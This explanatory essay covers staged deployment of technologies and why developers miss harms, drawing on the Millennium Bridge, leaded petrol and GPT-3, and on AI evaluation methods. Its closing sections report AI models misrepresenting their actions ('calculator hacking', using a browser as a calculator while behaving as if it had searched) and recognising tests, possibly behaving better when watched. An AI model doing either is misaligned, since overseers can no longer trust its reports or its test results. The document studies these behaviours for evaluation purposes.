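# Why developers cannot foresee every harm of a technology, and how staged deployment is used to find harms early

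## What staged deployment is and what it is meant to find out

In staged deployment, developers give people access to a new product in steps, and use what they learn from each step to decide what to do next. They do this because some harms appear only when many people use a product at once, or use it in ways that nobody tried beforehand.

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, is a simple case. It opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed sideways under the crowd that day. The operators closed it two days later, and it stayed shut until February 2002 while engineers fitted dampers to absorb the movement. A few people walking across would have felt nothing. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, traced the sway to the way people keep their balance. When the deck is already moving slightly, each walker's steps on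 average push it a little in the direction of the movement, and with enough walkers the pushes overcome the bridge's resistance. Before 2000, bridge designers had paid little attention to sideways vibration because a walker's sideways push is only about a tenth of the downward one, and they assumed that a crowd's small pushes would not add up to much.

This problem is harder for artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories. A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, has far more uses than a footbridge, which people mostly just walk across. Its users may ask for a poem, a tax return or malware, and developers cannot test every possible request before release.

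### Stages and gates

A stage is a period in which a defined group has defined access under defined monitoring. A gate is the decision between two stages to widen access, hold it or withdraw it. These definitions are stricter than common usage. A company that has few customers because it launched last week is running a stage only if it has decided who may use the product and what to monitor. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes staged release as release over a predetermined amount of time, with the intervals reserved for monitoring and research. If each step happens on its planned date whatever the monitoring finds, the release has no gates, because the findings don't affect who gets access.

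For an AI model the usual sequence runs as follows, with a gate before each widening of access.

1. Pre-deployment evaluation: the developer tests the model before the users in question get access. This includes red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model do harm so that the developer can fix the faults.
2. Internal deployment: the developer's own staff and systems use the model before outsiders have it.
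3. Limited preview: only selected outside organisations have access.
4. General availability: anyone who meets the ordinary terms can use the product.
5. Open weights, for some models only: the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone can download them.

Developers skip some of these steps and split others. In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began the release of its GPT-5.6 models with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned to make the models generally available within weeks. Developers can also reduce access after granting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's evaluations had missed. The company paused access,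 wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then partly restored access.

Reversals of this kind depend on hosting. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can carry out a rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version after somebody finds a fault, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts hosted models, which the operator can monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire, with published ones, which other people retrain, strip of safeguards, compress or merge with something else, and then upload for others to alter again. The developer of a published model has evaluated only the original, not the versions that other people make from it.

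Other fields used forms of staged deployment long before AI laboratories did. Drug companies give a new medicine to a small group of people and move on to larger groups only if the results are acceptable. Software engineers run canary releases, in which they send a small share of users to the new version of a program, compare its errors with those of the old version, and roll back if the new version does worse.

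### Three purposes

People give three reasons for deploying in stages, often together. They want to learn about harms nobody knew of, to limit the damage while they learn, and to give others time to prepare. Each of these goals calls for arranging the deployment differently.

The case for using staged deployment to learn about harms rests largely on experience such as that described in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a hosted language model, in June 2020, starting with a private beta. It had prepared above all for influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to spread misleading political content. It later stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of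 this misuse, and had anticipated other kinds without expecting them to be so common. It therefore learned from actual use both what kinds of misuse to expect and how common they were.

OpenAI also found that one of its safeguards rested on a wrong guess. It had capped the length of the model's outputs because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles written by hand. A pilot study of long outputs showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. This is OpenAI's account of its own programme and counts only the misuse it caught. In the same post, the company asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. Even so, the account is decent evidence that using a technology can reveal problems that planning missed.

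A staged release can limit damage even if developers learn nothing from it. If five hundred people have access to a faulty product, the fault can injure at most five hundred users. Limiting the number of users protects less when the danger is what users do to other people, since one user with a capable hacking tool could harm thousands, so developers also restrict what each user can do. OpenAI's early measures for GPT-3 included reviews of each proposed use, quotas on the amount of text and limits on the rate of requests.

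The third purpose depends on people outside the company. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, hoped that publishing GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, gradually would give researchers a chance to mitigate misuse and the public time to become more wary of what it reads. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applies the idea to whole economies, arguing that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the mental work people do, gives institutions time to adapt and to put regulation in place. This works only if outsiders know roughly what is coming and when, and use the time they have.

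A stage can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose a company gives a chatbot that answers questions about medicines to forty hospital pharmacists for two months, under a confidentiality agreement. Damage stays low because a pharmacist will spot a wrong dose, but for the same reason the company learns little about what happens when a frightened parent asks the question at night. The poison control centres that will take the resulting calls cannot prepare, because they don't know the product exists. If the company instead opens the chatbot to everyone in one small country, it will learn far more, but the people there will suffer the harms it learns from. If it publishes a full description and a launch date six months ahead, the poison control centres will have time to prepare, but the company will learn nothing about how people use the chatbot.

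OpenAI mixes purposes in its explanation of iterative deployment, its name for releasing successive models and learning from the use of each before releasing the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for it: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Limiting damage is not on the list, which makes sense for a policy about a succession of models, any of which might go to everybody on its first day. The post does allow that riskier models may one day need to be restricted to constrained environments or trusted users. But a company can practise iterative deployment without staging the release of any single product, so the policy is not evidence to an outside observer that a particular launch was staged.

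### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019, "staged release" meant releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 first and the largest nine months later, so that findings from the smaller versions could inform decisions about the larger ones. The stages limited how capable the public model was, but anyone could download each version once it was out.

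With GPT-3, OpenAI instead expanded the group of users in stages. It kept the model on its own servers, admitted users from a waitlist, and dropped the waitlist after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. This is what "staged" usually means today. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, asks developers of the most advanced hosted models to deploy them in limited, experimental environments before considering full deployment. It also describes the practice as emerging and less explored than other safeguards, which is a reason to recommend it less confidently than people now do.

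Some advocates of openness still use the term differently. A technical developer quoted in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests releasing research papers first, then hosted access, and finally the weights. Each stage adds a new kind of access, and the release cannot be rolled back after the last one. Anyone who reads that a company "staged" a release therefore needs to find out what it held back at each step.

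In an early 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI said it had withheld GPT-2 because it then believed AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, which led it to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". It contrasted this with iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already followed the iterative philosophy, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The 2019 account by Solaiman and colleagues, including Brundage, supports him on this point. They wrote that they were using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones.

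### Two conditions

Staged deployment works only if early users' experience reveals the harms later users would suffer, and if the developer is free and willing to stop the rollout.

The bridge shows how the condition about early users can fail even when those users are perfectly ordinary people. Write c₀ for the bridge's natural damping, its tendency to calm down after a disturbance, and σ for the average amount that each walker adds to it. Belykh and colleagues found that σ is negative over a wide range of walking speeds. With N walkers the total damping is

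c = c₀ + Nσ

and it falls below zero once N exceeds −c₀/σ. Under that number the sway dies away. Over it, the sway grows exponentially. If the operators had opened the bridge in stages, admitting groups smaller than the critical number and watching for trouble, every group would have crossed in comfort and the operators would have gained false confidence. They would have done better to measure the damping itself. The formula has it falling with each walker added, so engineers could have seen the margin shrink before anybody felt the deck move. The estimate would have been rough, since the effect varies a good deal between walkers, but a rough warning would have been worth having.

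With AI models, the more familiar worry is that early users do not represent the people who will use the model later. Developers tend to pick partners they trust, who are unlikely to include fraudsters, lonely teenagers or speakers of a language in which nobody tested the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that staged release may not reveal every use, and suggests that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Early users may also fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and they would have less reason to fear this if the developer did not control the list. A neutral third party would widen the range of uses observed, but a small group would still behave differently from a large one.

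The other condition is that the developer must be free to stop, which is partly a technical matter. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned in 2022 to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. After that, the company could no longer withhold them, whatever it learned from hosted users.

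A developer's willingness to delay wider release is harder to see from outside, and it depends a good deal on where the developer places the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported Brundage's other complaint about the 2025 post, that it subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Suppose a two-month preview yields six reports of alarming behaviour, none of which the developer can reproduce. A company that requires proof of danger before it will wait would go ahead with the release, while one that requires evidence of safety before it will widen access would continue the preview and keep looking.

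OpenAI's pause of its long-running model in 2026 is an example of a developer stopping, but it affected the company's own staff, and that is about the easiest stage at which to stop. A developer that withdraws a model from paying customers loses revenue and goodwill, and some of those customers will have built products on the model.

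## Why developers miss harms before release

Withdrawing a product is costly, so developers have good reason to look for its harms before anybody depends on it, but they still miss many. Nobody could have predicted some of these harms. In other cases, developers fail to look in obvious places, or see a danger and go ahead anyway.

The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the standard account of such failures in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He gave five reasons why people's actions have unexpected effects, both good and bad.

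The simplest reason is ignorance. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, presented a new kind of refrigerant, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators of the time used gases that could catch fire or poison people, and CFCs did neither. Nobody knew that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked that out in 1974. Merton also counted as ignorance cases where people could find out more but decide that they have better uses for their time.

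Developers also make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Bridge designers assumed that a crowd's sideways pushes would not add up to much, because they had not on most earlier bridges.

Merton called his next reason the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the intended result so badly that they never consider what else may follow. For example, a researcher with a conference deadline in three weeks is unlikely to spend a week imagining how criminals might use the software.

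Values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act on a principle whatever the consequences. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, is of Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, grew rich as a result, and then became less austere because of their wealth. Some programmers are similarly committed to open source, the principle that anyone may use and change a program. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with contributors to open-source deepfake software, which makes fake videos of real people. The contributors felt that the principle left them unable to control what others did with their work.

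Finally, making a prediction can change the outcome. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would gather in fewer and fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Merton thought the forecast helped spur workers to organise, which then slowed the trend. Similarly, a developer that announces a defence against long propaganda articles gives propagandists a reason to write short ones.

Only ignorance and error are clearly gaps in knowledge. People driven by interest or principle may have access to all the facts, and more facts will not necessarily change what they do.

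### Collingridge's dilemma

Even when ignorance is the only problem, developers tend to learn the facts late. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, its developers could easily change it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

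Leaded petrol, another of Midgley's inventions, went on sale in the United States in 1923. By the time the government began to phase it out in the 1970s, carmakers had designed engines around it and refineries had built their production around it. The ban on its use in road vehicles took full effect only in 1996.

Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct, rather than try harder to predict. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs so that a mistake wastes less money. It also helps if people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and if the mistake leaves them not much worse off than the right choice would have. He therefore favoured taking small steps and keeping several options open over making a single large commitment. His case studies included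 nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. Such technologies can be cheap to run at scale if the original decision was right, but a wrong decision is slow and expensive to correct.

Staged deployment applies this advice to a single product. A developer with fifty preview customers has only those fifty to notify if it finds a fault, and few of them will have built much on the model. Faults become harder to correct at each stage, so the developer should do its most thorough checks while the group is small. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can no longer undo the release.

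Genus and Stirling point out, however, that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to make sure those people have any influence. A developer may leave a harm uncorrected even when fixing it would cost almost nothing, because the people harmed are not customers and nobody has consulted them.

### Why general-purpose AI is hard to foresee

*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists the kinds of risk that people find hardest to manage, including those that depend on how people respond to an innovation and those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". A general-purpose AI model poses both kinds of risk.

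Developers miss harms partly because a technology can have so many uses. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that helps people think of harms by building a tree from a product's uses to the people each use affects, and then to the harms those people might suffer. For a product with three uses, this takes an afternoon. With a hundred uses, ten affected groups for each use and five possible harms for each group, somebody has to judge 5,000 possible harms. General models have far more than a hundred uses, and users think up most of them after release.

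Developers also don't know everything a model can do when they finish training it, so they can't test for misuse of abilities they haven't found. They train a language model largely by having it predict text, without listing the abilities it should acquire. People discover those abilities by experimenting, and Wang and colleagues note that they keep finding more in new settings. After OpenAI released GPT-3, customers discovered a useful ability: it could draw together large collections of written feedback, which OpenAI described as previously infeasible.

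Users then adapt to the product. Some do it to defeat the safeguards, or just to see what happens. One researcher told Do and colleagues about a prototype that drew more than a million adversarial inputs, which are inputs devised to make it fail. The team had expected few people to try it, and spent nights debugging it and answering critics. Other users adapt without meaning any harm. A participant in the *BLIP* study (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) recalled deliberately speaking in a way that a voice assistant would find easier to understand, and felt that this had fundamentally changed their behaviour. An hour-long test ends before people have formed such habits.

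Connecting the model to other systems multiplies the possibilities again. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions over many steps. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM. One developer described a risk that came from combining two tools. A search engine may be safe by itself, but an agent that can also read a confidential sales database could paste customers' secrets into a search. The remedy was to prevent the agent from using the two together. An agent with twenty tools has 190 pairs of tools, and longer chains add more combinations.

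Small errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time. A developer who tests each step separately will see a success rate of 99 per cent. Part of the system may also belong to somebody else. In another of the IBM cases, an agent relied on a tool from a second team, which did not consider a vulnerability in its code a priority.

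Failures that are rare in testing become regular at scale. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a test of a few thousand will almost certainly miss it, but it will turn up daily in a product that handles millions of conversations a day.

### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

Preparation does not remove these difficulties, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022 shows. The company had worked on malicious uses of AI since 2018 and had consulted outside experts. It then designed its customer rules and its systems for detecting violations around the risks this research had identified, chiefly misleading political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, malware. It had planned less for the medical spam and racist role-play that followed, and its cap on output length did little to reduce violations.

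OpenAI found gaps in the tests available at the time, so a model could score well on them and still cause problems in use. Some academic benchmarks measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of offensive output together as toxicity. Some used multiple-choice questions, although the danger came from what the model would write freely, and some used prompts unlike those that real users type. Benchmarks also left out types of output that the company had come to associate with misuse, such as erotic content.

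Other problems had less to do with the limits of foresight. OpenAI admits that it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project rather than a product, and so removed toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. The risk of racist chatbots was already known by 2020, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages.

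OpenAI could not have learned from older cases how common each kind of misuse would be. Getting this wrong is serious because a company with a limited number of reviewers has to decide what they should look for.

### How well developers foresee harms when asked

Interviews with developers, studies of the documents they write, and experiments all suggest that developers could foresee more harms than they do.

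Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, all of whom had built systems in their research. Eighteen could recall a time when their work had unintended consequences. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. The sample is small, but people are more likely to exaggerate their own diligence than to play it down, so the finding that nobody considered consequences proactively is fairly convincing.

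Some researchers said they relied on their university's ethics board, although the American rules for such boards exclude a project's effects on society from review. Others trusted their good intentions. One said that because their research aimed to reduce an existing problem, it made no sense to worry about negative consequences.

Requiring researchers to write about consequences has helped only a little. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring a broader impact statement with each paper. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements. Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of such statements and report that researchers kept returning to the same topics, such as privacy and bias, often without concrete detail. One person interviewed by Do and colleagues pointed out that the requirement makes researchers think about consequences when they write up a study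 rather than when they design it.

Developers in industry have products to defend, so they pay more attention to some risks than to others. The 35 IBM developers, who had all worked on reducing the risks of an agent, readily named dangers close to the product's purpose, such as inaccurate answers or an agent that ignores its access rules, but found wider effects on society harder to anticipate. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, expertise or clear lines of responsibility, and one had found "zero resources available". IBM had an ethics board and AI governance software, so there is little reason to expect more foresight from a start-up with neither.

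*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks developers warn about with the harms that later make the news. It drew on 461,181 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the template's request to fill them in. The researchers then sorted the risks that developers did mention, along with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Bias and technical failure made up about 81 per cent of the developers' mentions and 51 per cent of the incidents. Malicious use made up 4 per cent of the mentions and over 22 per cent of the incidents, most of them fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

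The comparison is rough because journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a slow decline in job quality, and many people who upload models to Hugging Face have no product or customers. But these biases would have to be very large to explain a fivefold gap. Academic researchers came closer, with malicious use making up 17 per cent of the risks in a repository compiled from their work. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups neglect such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. That explains why developers would fail to predict a particular scam, but it does less to explain why they would fail to mention scams at all.

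Collingridge thought that people who knew little about a new technology could still avoid the biggest mistakes by studying decisions about similar ones, and several tools are now meant to make this practical. Pang and colleagues built a searchable catalogue of about 5,700 summaries of past harms from digital technology. They asked nine computer scientists to list possible harms in their own fields, first from memory, then with an online search, and last with the catalogue, allowing up to 15 minutes for each step. The participants listed an average of 6.11 harms from memory, then added 3.88 by searching online and 7.00 with the catalogue. All nine ended the first step early because they had run out of ideas, having named just over a third of the harms they would eventually list.

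Some of the gain may come from extra time, since everyone used the catalogue last and spent longest on it. But the catalogue also seems to have broadened the lists, because most participants had kept to their own specialism until they saw it. One participant, who had published several papers on social media and mental health, named mostly mental health problems from memory and found more of the same online. With the catalogue, the participant added problems involving privacy, the economy, bots and free speech.

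Tools can help developers list more harms, but the longer list may not be better. Wang and colleagues gave 42 people who were building AI applications one of three aids: their own tool, a simplified version of it, or an existing written guide. Before and after using the aid, participants listed harms for a similar product without help. On average, users of the full tool named 2.42 more harms than before and users of the simplified version named 3.00 more, while the written guide made almost no difference. Raters with experience in responsible AI judged the new harms to be about as likely and as severe as the old ones.

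That last result means little because the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people can quickly learn to name more harms, but even specialists cannot agree on which ones to worry about. A more recent tool, *RiskLens* (2026), is meant to help with this by ranking past incidents by how closely their technical features, operation and users match those of the planned product. This can make a list of harms more relevant, but there are no past incidents to rank for a harm that has never happened.

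### The objection that the harms were foreseeable

If about ten minutes with a catalogue can make a specialist's list about 70 per cent longer, even after an online search, many of the harms that developers call unintended must have been possible to find. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that the term itself does damage. Merton wrote of unanticipated consequences, meaning those that people did not expect. "Unintended" also covers results that people can fully expect, such as frightening someone by speeding through a village. Do and colleagues quote Parvin and Pollock's argument that people can use the vaguer word to escape responsibility for "the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". The word makes a harm sound too difficult or messy for anyone to have dealt with before it became someone else's problem. *Unintended Consequences*, a short summary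 of the argument, adds that dwelling on what designers intended draws attention away from the social system around a product and towards quick technical fixes.

A company that says it releases a technology gradually because no one can foresee every harm can use the same reason to excuse any harm that follows, including harms it never looked for. Sometimes people did foresee the outcome. One researcher told Do and colleagues that a computer vision project had made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not anticipated this, but the agency had intended it, since, in the researcher's words, "that is kind of why they were funding us".

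The objection holds in a large share of cases, but it can go too far. After an accident, almost any harm looks foreseeable because someone will have mentioned it. Wang and colleagues ended up with 989 harms for a handful of simple products, and a developer who treated each as a forecast would never release anything. To blame a developer for missing a harm, a critic has to show that a reasonable inquiry would have identified it as worth acting on.

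### Unforeseeable, overlooked and discounted harms

Missed harms can be unforeseeable, overlooked or discounted. A harm is unforeseeable if no reasonable inquiry before release would have revealed it. It is overlooked if such an inquiry would have revealed it but nobody looked, and discounted if somebody foresaw it but the decision-makers gave it too little weight.

An outside judge can often use documents written before the release to tell whether a harm was discounted, overlooked or unforeseeable. If the developer's own records or a public warning named the harm and nobody acted, it was probably discounted. If the records leave it out but similar incidents had already been published, it was overlooked. The developer has a good claim that the harm was unforeseeable only if neither its records nor public sources mentioned the harm or anything similar. If a developer keeps no records, a judge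 should presume that it did not look for harms, so that it does not benefit from the lack of evidence.

The damage from Midgley's CFCs was unforeseeable in 1930 because the chemistry that explains it was unknown, but the damage from his other invention, leaded petrol, was discounted. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned publicly that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and called for further study, which the government left largely to the industry. The lead industry funded the laboratory of Robert Kehoe. Genus and Stirling recount that Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s and that his findings set an erroneous threshold for safe exposure.

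The sway of the Millennium Bridge was an overlooked harm. In 1993 the Japanese engineer Yozo Fujino and colleagues had described a footbridge that moved sideways under a crowd, and a literature search could have found their paper. GPT-3 is a mixed case. Racist role-play was foreseeable after Tay, and so was spam, which is about as old as email. But OpenAI could learn how common each would be only from use.

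Staged deployment is the right remedy for unforeseeable harms, which by definition no prior research can find, but it works only for harms that appear while the stage is running. If General Motors had sold ten thousand refrigerators and watched them for five years, it would have found nothing wrong with CFCs. Collingridge's approach protects better against such slow and diffuse harms. It involves keeping alternatives available and not becoming so dependent on one product that giving it up takes decades.

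Staged deployment is only part of the answer to overlooked harms. A developer can find many of them sooner and more cheaply by searching incident databases, reading about similar products and asking the people likely to be harmed. If it skips this work and waits for the preview, problems it could have read about hurt its first users. Staging is still useful for finding harms that this research misses, since the research has to stop at some point, and for measuring how often a known problem occurs.

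Staged deployment helps least with harms that developers foresaw but discounted, because the decision-makers already have the warning. One IBM developer postponed work on the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Another team with too few engineers "prioritized other functionalities first". A preview might produce examples of either problem, but neither team had denied that its problem existed. Commercial interest often determines how much weight such a warning gets, and more monitoring does not change that interest.

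Evidence from a stage of deployment can persuade someone who honestly doubted a warning, provided they say beforehand what would change their mind. Otherwise the stage may do harm, because the company can tell each critic that it is watching closely. A committee gave much the same answer in 1926 when it called for further study of leaded petrol, and drivers kept buying the fuel for decades.

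## What to establish before outsiders get access, and internal use as the first stage

Before outsiders get access, a developer has to decide which harms it must rule out by testing and which it can leave to a monitored stage. Monitoring is reasonable for harms the developer can still correct after noticing them, such as a chatbot giving a preview customer bad advice about a spreadsheet. The developer needs to test beforehand for harms it would otherwise discover too late, such as the chatbot helping somebody start an epidemic.

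### Which harms cannot wait

Some harms would be so large that developers need to test for them before outsiders get access. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing for dangers that could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or cause comparable disruption, such as a war. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for regulatory purposes. The *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people in one incident or do a billion dollars of damage.

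A small harm can also be permanent. If an agent emails a patient's medical records to a stranger, the developer cannot take back the email, even after fixing the agent. Developers can leave a harm to be found during a monitored stage if one occurrence does little damage, somebody is likely to notice it, and the developer can put it right. Most wrong answers and needless refusals meet these conditions.

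Some harms fit neither group. Shevlane and colleagues leave out "structural risks", which depend heavily on the society and economy around a model, because testing the model reveals little about them. A preview would also miss some of these risks, such as a slow loss of skilled jobs, just as it would have missed the damage from CFCs.

To rule out an extreme harm, a developer can try to show that the model lacks the ability to cause it. If the model has that ability, the developer needs evidence that safeguards will stop people from misusing it and that the model will not use it unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses them or the model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

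Anthropic's treatment of biological and chemical weapons shows both approaches. The company concluded that Mythos Preview could not give an expert team the help it would need to make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, so it relied on safeguards for that risk, including filters that check conversations as they happen.

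### Lists, red teams and capability tests

Listing uses and the people they affect, as developers do in the trees they build with Farsight, takes little effort and helps a team decide what to test. Suppose a housing association wants a model to draft letters to tenants. Housing officers would use the model, but a mistaken eviction notice would hurt a tenant, who has no account and no way to report a bad answer. A team that lists affected groups will probably think of this risk and can have somebody check such letters before they go out. The list won't show how often the model will make the mistake, and it will miss harms that depend on abilities nobody has discovered.

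Red teaming can show whether a determined person could bring about a harm on the list. To test whether Mythos Preview could help with biological weapons, Anthropic gave experts a version without the usual refusals and asked them to compare it with other sources of help. They found the model strong at combining published research, even across fields, but weak at work that needed new approaches. It overcomplicated its designs and was poor at choosing feasible plans over infeasible ones.

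A successful red-team attack proves that a fault exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. Red teams can also be very small. Anthropic used two experts to red-team for chemical weapons. Because red teamers choose requests that are likely to cause trouble, their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter the fault.

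In a capability test, the developer gives the model tasks with checkable answers and counts how many it completes. This works until the tasks become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough, since a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the exercises require.

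Outside testers gave Mythos Preview harder exercises. It was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system. But the model did better the more text the testers let it produce, so its scores show only the minimum it can do, and it may succeed at tasks it failed if given a higher limit.

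Because its models reach the maximum score on so many tests, Anthropic based its judgement that catastrophic risks remain low partly on trends across models and on reports from its own staff. It describes the trends as noisy and the reports as subjective. It also admits finding oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

### Replaying real requests

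A developer also needs to know how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and an automated audit looked for new kinds. Because the researchers sampled the conversations evenly, they could use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then check the forecast.

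They tried this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect that their test set-up differed from the live product,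 and say they have since fixed this. They also found that an audit of replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

Replays include only what people asked an earlier model, so they omit the requests people will think of once they have a more capable one. They are also of little use against catastrophic harms because, as Williams and colleagues point out, even a replay of a million conversations will probably miss the rarest failures.

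Agents are harder to replay because they read files, send requests and change things. An untested model doing this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. With no extra help, the imitation fooled a model acting as judge only 11.6 per cent of the time. Giving the imitator the original session, the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5 per cent, about what would be expected if the judge were guessing.

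Outside researchers lack a company's logs, but they can make rougher forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### Models that suspect a test

Replays also look like ordinary use, which matters because models have become good at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify sessions as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the sessions in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of both real conversations and replays. It seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

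Models also consider, without prompting, whether they are being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, and found that it privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, the company counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. This stricter measure gave a figure of 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

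If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its results will look too good. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. But a model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

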